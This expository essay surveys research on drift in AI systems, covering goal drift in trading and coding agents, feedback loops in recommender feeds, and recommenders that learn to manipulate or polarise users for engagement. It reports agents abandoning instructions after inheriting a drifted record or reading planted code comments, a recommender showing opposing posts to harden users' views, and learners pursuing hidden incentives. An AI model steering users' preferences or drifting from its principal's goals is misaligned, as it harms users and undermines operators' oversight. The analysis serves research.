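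*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Over 30 rounds of trading under pressure, only GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, drifted more than slightly. The researchers then gave the other models a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its goal, along with the record of how it had done so. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in the first test, now mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. In a harder version with a planned change of goal partway through, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Several others bought the right shares with new money but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

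When Menon and colleagues moved the takeover test to a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B stayed noticeably off course, so the effect depends a good deal on the task. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody retrained them during a run, and the record of earlier actions caused the drift. A feed's choices change in much the same way as a user's history grows. *Agent Drift* (2026) likewise attributes drift in groups of agents to accumulated context, since their parameters stay fixed.

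Menon and colleagues measure goal drift by comparing each portfolio with the goal, whereas decision drift is measured against the agent's earlier choices. An agent that ignored its instructions in the same way every round would have the maximum goal drift score of 1 but a decision drift of 0. An agent that moved from one profitable company to another every quarter would have high decision drift but no goal drift.

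Evidence from actual use is less precise. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into twelve kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. It codes 56 of them (8 per cent) as "accumulated behavioral drift". A person was involved at every step in 43 of these, and the agent worked largely on its own in the other 13. One case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist messages within sixteen hours as it adapted to users' input. Another is a Claude model that ran an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers persuaded it to cut prices and give away goods until the business went broke.

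Wang and colleagues caution that their counts show which failures get reported, not how common each one is. Their category is also wider than decision drift because it includes behaviour that has moved away from "what the user currently wants". A system that never changed could therefore fall into the category if its user's wants changed.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an operator freezes a feed's parameters and settings on launch day. A user watches a few diet clips, and each week after that the feed contains more dieting content and less of everything else. The operator can correctly say that the policy hasn't changed, because replaying the launch-day history would still produce the launch-day feed, which gives a distance of 0. The user is also right that dieting has gone from 10 to 35 per cent of the feed, because they are comparing the two feeds they actually received, which are a distance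 of 0.25 apart.

Since the definition concerns what a system chooses, the narrowing feed counts as decision drift, all of it due to the history. By the same definition, a thermostat drifts every winter. Calling something drift is not in itself a criticism, and people who buy a thermostat know how it will respond to cold. By contrast, someone who approved the feed after looking at launch-day posts saw how the policy treated one history and learned little about how it would treat later ones. If only changes of policy counted as drift, a feed could become almost unrecognisable to its user and still not count as having drifted.

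The other case is a tutor that stays fixed while its pupils change. If the maths program described earlier keeps its original parameters and threshold, and this year's pupils arrive knowing more, they answer more questions correctly and the program sets less drill. Its choices have drifted overall, but it still treats identical records identically, and the school would want it to behave this way.

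Now suppose that pupils start looking answers up, so that those who lack a skill get 30 per cent of the questions right instead of 20. The program still passes anyone with two correct answers out of two, but the share of these passing pupils who lack the skill has doubled from about 5 to about 10 per cent. The problem is that the program still responds to any given record as it did before.

### Choosing a reference point

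AI safety researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to penalise agents for side effects, because they had to decide what to compare the resulting world with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes three baselines, each with a counterpart for feeds and teaching programs.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which here means the state at launch. An agent penalised for every departure from it has a reason to interfere by blocking changes it did not cause. *Low impact agency* (2023) rejects this baseline because it would cause stagnation. A feed that had to keep its launch-day mix would suppress news of an election, and a tutor launched in September would still be setting the same exercises in May.

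Another option is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This can reward an agent for undoing its own work, which the researchers call offsetting. For example, a tutoring system would score best if its pupils forgot the fractions it had taught them. For a feed, it is unclear what doing nothing means, because showing posts in chronological order is also a way of choosing them. An operator can instead keep an unchanged copy of the launch model and run it alongside the live one. This isolates the effect of updates well, but the copy becomes more outdated every month, so a growing gap between the two may reflect the copy's age rather than a problem with the live model.

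The remaining baseline starts from the previous step, like comparing this week's feed with last week's. It removes the reward for offsetting and detects sudden faults quickly, but it misses slow change. If the feed in the example moved in twelve equal steps, each would measure about 0.02, so a weekly alarm set at 0.05 would never go off.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that inaction is not always safe. Behaviour at launch is not always safe either. If a feed showed a child too much dieting content from the start, a distance of 0 in week 12 means that it still does. I doubt that any single reference point is enough. Launch day is the right one for checking whether a system still behaves as it did at approval, and last week is better for noticing a recent fault.

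### When drift is a fault

The size of a drift does not determine whether it is a fault. A feed that replaces a quarter of its sport with comedy may bother nobody, whereas one in which self-harm posts rise from zero to 1 per cent could harm users even though it has moved by only 0.01.

Drift could instead be defined by the system's objective. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as an unauthorised shift in an agent's governing objective. An agent told to read research papers has drifted if it starts sending emails, but an agent that fixes a login bug and also updates a related security library has only refined its task. This distinction is sensible for agents given specific tasks, but under it nearly nothing a feed does would count as drift. The feed in the example may have pursued viewing time throughout.

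A better test is whether the principal would endorse the change if they knew about it. A school would endorse harder exercises for pupils who have improved, but would probably object if the program had become stricter because of a faulty refit. The principal also needs to know what caused the change. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to save time by skipping a repeated security check, and planted comments in the code in favour of the check. By the ninth of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini was disobeying the instruction in every run. Many employers would welcome the extra security, but they would be less pleased that anyone able to edit the code could steer the agent with a few comments.

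The test is harder to apply when the person who has to endorse the change has changed too. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. They also imagine Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. He would never want to see conspiracy material before the change, but would always want to see it afterwards. If the later Bob is the judge, a system can earn approval by changing him, but if the earlier Bob is the judge, he can never legitimately change his mind. Judging by how Bob would have developed without the system avoids both problems, but it rules out helping him become better than he would have been on his own, which is what people want from a teacher.

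Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either permits influence people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. Under their most cautious proposal, a system is acceptable only if every earlier and later version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. A good maths program might do better, since a pupil who wants to understand fractions in October will probably still be glad of it in June. The standard seems to me more useful for sorting cases than for deciding them. It separates cases where the earlier and later selves agree, which leave little to argue about, from those where somebody still has to make a judgment because no measure of distance can settle the disagreement.

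Strictly speaking, a feed's principal is its operator, not its user. An operator paid by advertisers might endorse a drift towards dieting content that keeps people watching. The system would then have served its principal, but the user would still have grounds for complaint.

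## Drift that a system causes through its own data

A feed that shows more dieting clips records more views of dieting clips, and a model retrained on those views will probably recommend even more of them. Engineers call this a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's choices shape the data it uses to make later choices. The loop can greatly change what a feed shows even if the operator edits nothing and the outside world stays the same. The size of the change depends mostly on how strongly people respond to what the feed shows them.

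### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when such a loop settles. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A prediction can also make itself less accurate, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it up.

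Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model in use. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the operator deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. Each retraining picks the parameters that best fit the data collected under the current model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

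where the loss $\ell$ measures the model's error on one example $z$. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower error after deployment, counting the way each one changes the population.

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The other two describe the loss: $\gamma$ is how sharply it curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ is how fast its slope changes when the data change. If

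$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Without any one of these assumptions, it may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, everyone does the opposite of what the model forecasts, so the retrained model flips between 0 and 1 for ever. The theorem also covers small, frequent updates like those of ByteDance's Monolith, under a stricter condition.

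The condition does not carry over directly to large recommenders, because a neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the population as responding to the model's predictions instead of its parameters, and uses the same repeated retraining to search for stable points.

### A one-line model of a feed

Suppose that 10 per cent of users want posts on some topic whatever the feed does, and that recommending the topic creates further interest:

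$$\text{interest} = 0.10 + 0.6 \times \text{share recommended}.$$

The operator retrains the system every week, and the feed then gives the topic a share equal to the interest measured in the latest data. The table shows the topic's share over time in this feed and in a second feed with a coefficient of 1.2, both starting at 0.10.

| Retraining | Share with coefficient 0.6 | Share with coefficient 1.2 |
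|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 0.537 |
| 4 | 0.231 | 0.744 |
| 5 | 0.238 | 0.993 |
| In the end | 0.25 | 1, the upper limit |

With a coefficient of 0.6, the share approaches 0.25, because 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Each model fits its training data, yet the topic's share of the feed more than doubles. An engineer could notice that each week's interest is higher than the model predicted, by 0.06 at first, then 0.036, then 0.022. But this gap shrinks as the feed drifts, so an alarm based on prediction error would stop firing just as the feed is furthest from its starting point.

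For squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ equals 1 and the coefficient corresponds to $\varepsilon$, so the loop settles when the coefficient is below 1. This condition guarantees that the feed will settle, but not that it will stay near its starting point. The end point is 0.10 divided by one minus the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.5 leads to 0.20, 0.7 to 0.33 and 0.8 to 0.50. An operator with only a rough estimate of the coefficient could therefore be sure that the feed will settle but have little idea where.

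Above 1, the share grows until it reaches its maximum. The model still ends up fitting its data, since the feed then shows nothing else and everyone wants it. In a review also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount how economists in the 1950s proved that at least one self-confirming forecast must exist whenever a bounded outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model.

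The coefficient can also be negative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, fewer of them drop out than predicted. Suppose the dropout rate is 0.40 minus half the predicted risk. Starting from a prediction of 0.40, repeated retraining gives 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.275, which swing around a stable point of 0.267. The district would cut the students' help, increase it and cut it again, although its aims had not changed.

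### Stable is not optimal, and optimal is not good

At the feed's stable point, the model gives every user a 25 per cent chance of being interested. If the error is the squared difference between this forecast and what each user does (1 for interested, 0 for not), it averages 0.1875. If the model instead forecast no interest and the feed never recommended the topic, 10 per cent of users would still be interested, and the error would average 0.10. No other forecast has a lower average error, so this model is optimal. It is wrong about a tenth of users, but not recommending the topic leaves users more alike and therefore easier to predict.

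Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish these two routes to a low error as learning, which fits the population as it is, and steering, which moves the population to where the error is lower. "Optimal" here refers to the operator's loss and implies nothing about whether users are better off. (Whether real systems are rewarded for steering is a separate question.)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the population reacts weakly. They bound the distance by $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is how fast the loss can change with the data. In the one-line model the bound is 1.2, which is no help because the whole range is only 0 to 1. An operator also cannot easily check whether a stable point is close to optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that confirming stability takes only data collected under the current model, whereas confirming optimality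 requires knowing how people would react to every other model.

The basic theory also assumes a population without memory, in which the same model always produces the same data. Drift would then be easy to undo, because if the feed dropped the topic, interest would return to 0.10 the following week. But people who have spent a year acquiring a taste may well keep it, in which case restoring the launch model would not return their interest to its launch-day level.

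### Five kinds of loop

Recommendations might lead users to want a topic, or users might click on it only because it is at the top of the screen. The coefficient of 0.6 does not distinguish between these explanations. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by which part of the process a decision changes, and simulates each kind on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item, such as a video. The software recommended the video to anyone whose predicted interest exceeded 0.5, and it retrained after every round.

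| Loop | What a decision changes | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Group 2 shrinks from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | What users want | Interests move to the extremes |
| Feature | The recorded history | An early underestimate of group 2's interest disappears |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | Predictions become accurate quickly for group 1 and slowly for group 2 |
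| Outcome | How users react on this occasion | Predicted interest ends about 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2 |

Only the individual loop changes users' preferences. In the outcome loop, a recommendation raises the chance of a click without changing the user's real interest, so people can keep getting a kind of video they have never much cared for. The feature loop works through the user's recorded history and can help by making that history more accurate. The software started with records that understated group 2's interest, and new clicks corrected them.

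In the sampling loop, which has the most striking result, group 2 ends up with 8.9 per cent of the users. It started with a lower average interest in the video, 0.3 against 0.7. Anyone who did not get the recommendation left the platform, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. These rules are severe, since a real platform has other videos to offer and few people leave because it failed to recommend a particular one. But in a variant by De Pasquale and colleagues, the two groups started much closer, with a 50 and a 40 per cent chance of a recommendation, and one of them still came to dominate. An operator looking only at its current users might find them well served, because those who left would no longer be in the data.

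De Pasquale and colleagues also write out the individual loop as an equation. A user's opinion $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation $r$ pulls it a little way:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t.$$

The feed recommends content at 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With $\alpha = 0.1$, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten rounds. The policy does not change during these rounds, so freezing the model would not have prevented the drift. Mixing in some random content keeps opinions away from the extremes but lowers engagement, at least if people engage most with content they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with posts that enrage them.

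Engineers often call a feedback loop positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it dampens one. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles, and whether it settles in a desirable state. The one-line model supports their approach, because it amplifies interest at every step and still settles. However, their claim that positive feedback always destabilises a linear system is too strong, since this model is linear and unstable only if the coefficient reaches 1.

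### Runaway loops

A year before Perdomo and colleagues published their condition, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, had studied when one user's interest in an item runs away. They treat interest as a number $\mu$ with no upper or lower limit, and call it degenerate if it strays arbitrarily far from its starting value. In the simplest case,

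$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b.$$

Interest settles if $k$ lies between −2 and 0 and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 0. The one-line model uses $k = -0.4$ and $b = 0.10$.

Jiang and colleagues prove two results for the case where interest changes partly at random and the system never stops showing an item. Interest in the item is weakly degenerate, meaning that it will eventually pass any bound, if it always has a chance of rising when above some level and of falling when below it. A number that goes up or down by the toss of a coin meets this very mild condition, so weak degeneracy does not prove that a system reinforces anything. Strong degeneracy, in which interest goes to one extreme and stays there, also requires each step to be limited in size and the average step far from the centre to keep pointing outwards by at least some fixed amount.

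They then simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items at a time. The user's interest in an item shifted slightly each time they clicked or failed to click on it. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests produced extreme interests faster than bandit algorithms, which had to learn those interests. Random recommendations also produced extreme interests, but most slowly. Adding a little noise to the recommender with perfect knowledge sped up the drift, because it then happened to show items in which the user's interest became extreme faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

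The best remedies were continued exploration and a steadily growing supply of items, which kept any single item from appearing too often. An "item" in the model can also be a category, so a feed like X's, which replaces all its posts within two days, may still lack this protection if it keeps showing the same topic for years.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

More recent simulations start from real records. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase histories to simulate shoppers who bought on the same days as the real ones. The key setting is the adoption rate, the probability that a shopper picks from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the shopper chooses from a set of 40 per cent current bestsellers, 40 per cent personal favourites and 20 per cent unfamiliar items. *The Diversity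 Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with a different selection of Amazon shoppers and added Last.fm music listeners.

| | 2025 simulation | 2026 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,191 shoppers | 1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners |
| Simulated period | 24 months | 24 months |
| Retraining | Monthly, on the latest four months | Monthly, on all data so far; after a year, on the latest twelve months plus the starting data |
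| Individual diversity as adoption rises | Higher | Mostly higher, especially for music |
| Individual diversity as time passes | Not the main comparison | Lower at every adoption rate |

Both simulations use the Gini coefficient to measure diversity. It is 0 when purchases are spread equally over items and approaches 1 as they become concentrated on a few. In the 2025 simulation, going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average shopper's Gini coefficient by between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the recommender, which means individual shoppers bought a more diverse range of items. With most recommenders, however, purchases across all shoppers became less diverse, by up to 28 per cent. LightGCN caused the largest fall. It recommended only the 20 most popular items and more than doubled the overlap between shoppers' purchases. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender tested, reduced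 that overlap by up to a third and left collective diversity roughly unchanged. This result is hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that accuracy speeds up degeneration, although the two teams measured different things.

The 2026 simulation showed a similar pattern at the end of the two years. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective Gini coefficient for Amazon was 0.71 without adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. The researchers then followed each simulation month by month and found that individual diversity fell throughout, at every adoption rate. They concluded that the increase in individual diversity reported in earlier work was illusory.

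The two results are compatible. Suppose a shopper's Gini coefficient rises over two years from 0.50 to 0.60 without recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 with them. Recommendations then make the shopper's purchases more varied than they would have been, although purchases become less varied over time in both cases. Measuring the recommender's effect requires comparing the runs with and without it, and that comparison favours the 2025 reading.

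The decline over time is weaker evidence against recommenders than the 2026 paper suggests. It appears at every adoption rate tested, including 0, when nobody follows a recommendation, so something else must contribute to it. The rule for independent choices may contribute, because it draws on each person's own favourites and so has a feedback loop built in. The measure may also contribute, because repeat purchases tend to raise the Gini coefficient as purchase histories grow. For example, someone who has bought three things once each has a coefficient of 0, and buying one of them three more times raises it to 0.33.

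The individual Gini coefficient also leaves out items a person has never bought. A shopper who buys only coffee scores 0, the same as one who buys a hundred different things once each. The coefficient measures how evenly people spread their purchases, which is only part of diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues warn that, in music, SpectralCF's apparent improvement came from listeners spreading their attention differently over music they already played, not from discovering more.

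### What simulated users can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to cause drift. In the one-line model, the topic takes over a quarter of the feed even though nobody wants it to. Simulations also allow comparisons that no platform would run for two years, such as LightGCN against NeuMF with the same shoppers. However, the results hold only for people who behave according to the simulation's rules, and those rules can determine the result. Jiang and colleagues chose a response to clicks that, by their own theorem, makes interests degenerate, so their experiment could show how fast this happens but not whether it does.

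Real purchase histories only partly solve this problem. They supply who buys, when and how much, but the researchers still have to assume what each person would have bought under a different recommender. The 2025 paper lists price, brand loyalty and the search for novelty among the factors its simulated shoppers ignore, and calls for checks against real behaviour. It also leaves open how retraining frequency affects the outcome, which matters for systems that update every minute instead of every month.

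The strength of the response is the hardest thing to estimate from ordinary records. Suppose a platform's logs show a topic rising from 10 to 25 per cent of recommendations and then staying there, with 25 per cent of users wanting it. The one-line model explains this, but so does a population in which 25 per cent wanted the topic all along and the feed took several weeks to detect it. The two explanations differ only in their predictions for shares that the feed has not tried. If the operator raised the share to 35 per cent, interest would rise to 31 per cent under the one-line model but stay at 25 per cent if it had been fixed all along. Someone has to vary what real people see to determine which explanation is right. A simulation cannot determine this, because its author has to choose the response before running it.

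## Whether a system gains by changing its users

In the one-line model of a feed, a topic's share more than doubled although nothing in the weekly retraining rewarded the growth. Training can also favour a recommendation because it changes what the user wants. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The operator trains the system to maximise reward over a long period, such as a user's clicks over a year.
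2. What the system shows affects what the user comes to want.
3. Some wants are easier to satisfy than others.

If all three premises hold, moving users towards the easier wants earns more reward, so training favours policies that do it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues give two reasons to believe the third premise in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste produces more engagement than a mild one.

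A recommender can gain by changing its users even if nobody intends it to, because a click counts the same whether the system guessed the user's taste correctly or helped to create it months earlier. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as if it is maximising a measure that depends on that person acting against their own considered goals, such as staying healthy. This definition depends only on behaviour, so it can apply to a recommender whose designers meant no harm.

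The premises still do not guarantee the outcome, because training has to discover the link between a recommendation and a later change of taste.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Steering is one example: a recommender can become more accurate by changing users' interests or by driving away users whose behaviour is hard to predict. Such shifts can also be welcome, as when a driver brakes in response to a collision alarm and avoids the predicted crash.

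An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. For a recommender trained on one click at a time, an incentive to cultivate new tastes may be present but hidden, since the training never connects today's post with next month's clicks. Krueger and colleagues worry that operators unknowingly rely on the incentive staying hidden, and that a seemingly harmless change to the training could reveal it.

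They built two very small tests to see when that happens. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best guess in any single round is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average error now and removes all the error on the other number next time. A program fails the test if it learns to do this.

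The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the learner 0.5 in the current round but loses it 1 in the next. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it means the learner is responding to a future benefit it was supposed to ignore.

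Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though their own training still took no account of the future. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the copying then spreads.

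Some learners failed even when the copying took place after every round, so a longer view cannot fully explain the failures. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round and is now receiving the reward for that. Training can therefore reinforce cooperation as if it had earned the reward immediately. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in this way even without an outer loop, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

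Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner's cooperation benefits whichever learner comes next. Failures in both tests fell nearly to the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and copying after every round.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news site. In the simulation, showing an article always raised interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Since this drift was built in, the experiment could only test whether an outer loop increases it. Population-based training did increase it, moving users' interests faster and further and changing the mix of users faster, though it also made predictions accurate sooner. The extra shift appeared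 only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Context swapping may have failed because every recommendation on this site strengthens some interest whether or not the recommender benefits, so removing the benefit would leave that drift in place.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that plan ahead. It defines user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy for long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence opinions and would get more reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations never affected preferences. This definition separates tampering from ordinary personalisation, but an operator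 can apply it only in a simulation, because no real population has fixed preferences.

Their simulated feed showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. The researchers made each post from the other side increase the user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75 per cent, drawing on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own.

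The trained system first tested left-wing users' tastes with left-wing and centrist posts. In roughly the second quarter of the session it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the system could not polarise, got posts that matched their initial tastes.

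The system takes the detour because later gains can outweigh the early losses. As a rough example, suppose eight right-wing posts bring the left-wing user to the ceiling. Each loses the system 0.3 of an expected click, or 2.4 clicks in all, and every left-wing post after that brings in 0.35 more than before. The system makes up the loss after seven such posts and is 2.85 clicks ahead after fifteen. If it counted clicks over only ten posts in total, the detour would leave it with fewer clicks.

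A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that an operator might lose little by avoiding tampering. They acknowledge that their feed is far simpler than a real one. They also used a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, whereas large platforms use neural networks that lack this guarantee.

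### Safe shifts

To predict such effects before release, Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model infers users' preferences and simulates how those preferences would change under a new recommender. The operator then compares the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes it has some reason to trust. A safe shift could be no change from the user's initial preferences, or the "natural" change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, used as a stand-in for having no recommender.

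The comparison asks how much the chosen items would have appealed to the user who had changed only in the safe way:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item chosen at time $t$, $u_t$ the user's preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences after a safe shift. The distance $D$ is large if the items appeal mainly to preferences that the recommender has helped to create.

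The researchers tested the idea on simulated users who became more predictable, and therefore more profitable, as their tastes approached certain points. They trained some recommenders for engagement alone and penalised others for departing from the two safe shifts. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, measured by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
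|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement by recommending items that had negative value under users' initial preferences. The penalty corrected this but cut engagement by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few platforms would accept it voluntarily.

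Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. The learned model, used in place of that knowledge, still ranked the penalised long-horizon system above the unpenalised one. However, it overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. The model was therefore least accurate for the recommender that changed users most, which is the one an operator most needs to detect.

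In each of these early simulations, from 2020 to 2022, the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change people, so the results show only that a system can learn to exploit such a rule through training.

### Which preferences should count?

Using safe shifts also means deciding which version of a person should judge the system. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give each state of mind $\theta$ its own reward function $R_\theta$. A recommender trained on cumulative clicks in effect maximises

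$$R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(a_{H-1}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead and $a_t$ is its choice at step $t$. (In the paper, the reward can also depend on outside circumstances.) Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, $\theta_t$. For Bob, the man whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, the first conspiracy item is worth −100 and each later one 100, because by then he likes them. The total is −100 after one item, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that looks at least three steps ahead does best by converting him.

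A system cannot alter the standard if everything is judged by the initial state $\theta_0$, but it can still gain by influencing its users. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will act to keep him one. The standard can even reward changing someone. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he was miserable. Carroll and colleagues find that judging by natural preference shifts leads to the same result, which weakens one of the two yardsticks in the 2022 study.

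The mathematics does not determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe a fitness app that nudges people when they are tired. The users would rather be left alone at the time, but they appreciate the nudges once they feel energetic. This example has the same formal structure as Bob's, yet many people would welcome the app.

### Systems that look only a short way ahead

Many deployed recommenders do not plan as this argument assumes. X's formula adds up the predicted reactions to a single post and has no term for what the reader will want next month. Such a system may influence people, but its training does not reward it for the later benefits of that influence.

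Carroll and colleagues prove a result that partly supports this serious objection. In their model, a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the change raises the long-run average reward by any fixed amount, a system that plans over a long enough horizon will always do best by causing it. A shorter horizon can remove that incentive, either because changing the person takes too many steps or because too little time remains to benefit from the change.

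But a short horizon can also leave out losses that influence causes later. Clickbait wins a click now and loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a short horizon favours it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In another of the paper's examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 per step, while influencing them loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 steps would therefore create an incentive to influence the user, which a further increase to 20 would remove.

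Short horizons are also less common than the objection implies. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues already described a growing trend towards training for long-term engagement, and their examples included work by YouTube and Meta.

Even where a model is trained only to get the next click, its operator may select for longer-term effects on users. Operators choose between versions of a model with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Suppose version A of such a model gets 100 clicks per user every week. Version B gets 98 in the first week, but it gradually makes people keener on a topic it serves well, and its weekly total rises by two clicks each week. After one week, the operator would keep A. After four weeks, B leads by 404 clicks to 400, so the operator would keep B. The A/B test here plays the same role as the copying step in population-based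 training.

This outer loop is weaker than the one Krueger and colleagues simulated. An operator can choose only among the versions its engineers have built, and a two-week test cannot reward a change in users' tastes that takes a year. The incentive to change users therefore depends on how long the tests run and whether they measure clicks or something like retention.

It also depends on keeping each user with the same version. An operator could reassign users at random every day, as in context swapping, so that both versions shared the gains from changed tastes. That would make real long-term benefits equally hard to detect. Context swapping also failed on the simulated news site, which is another reason not to rely on it.

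### Chatbots trained on approval

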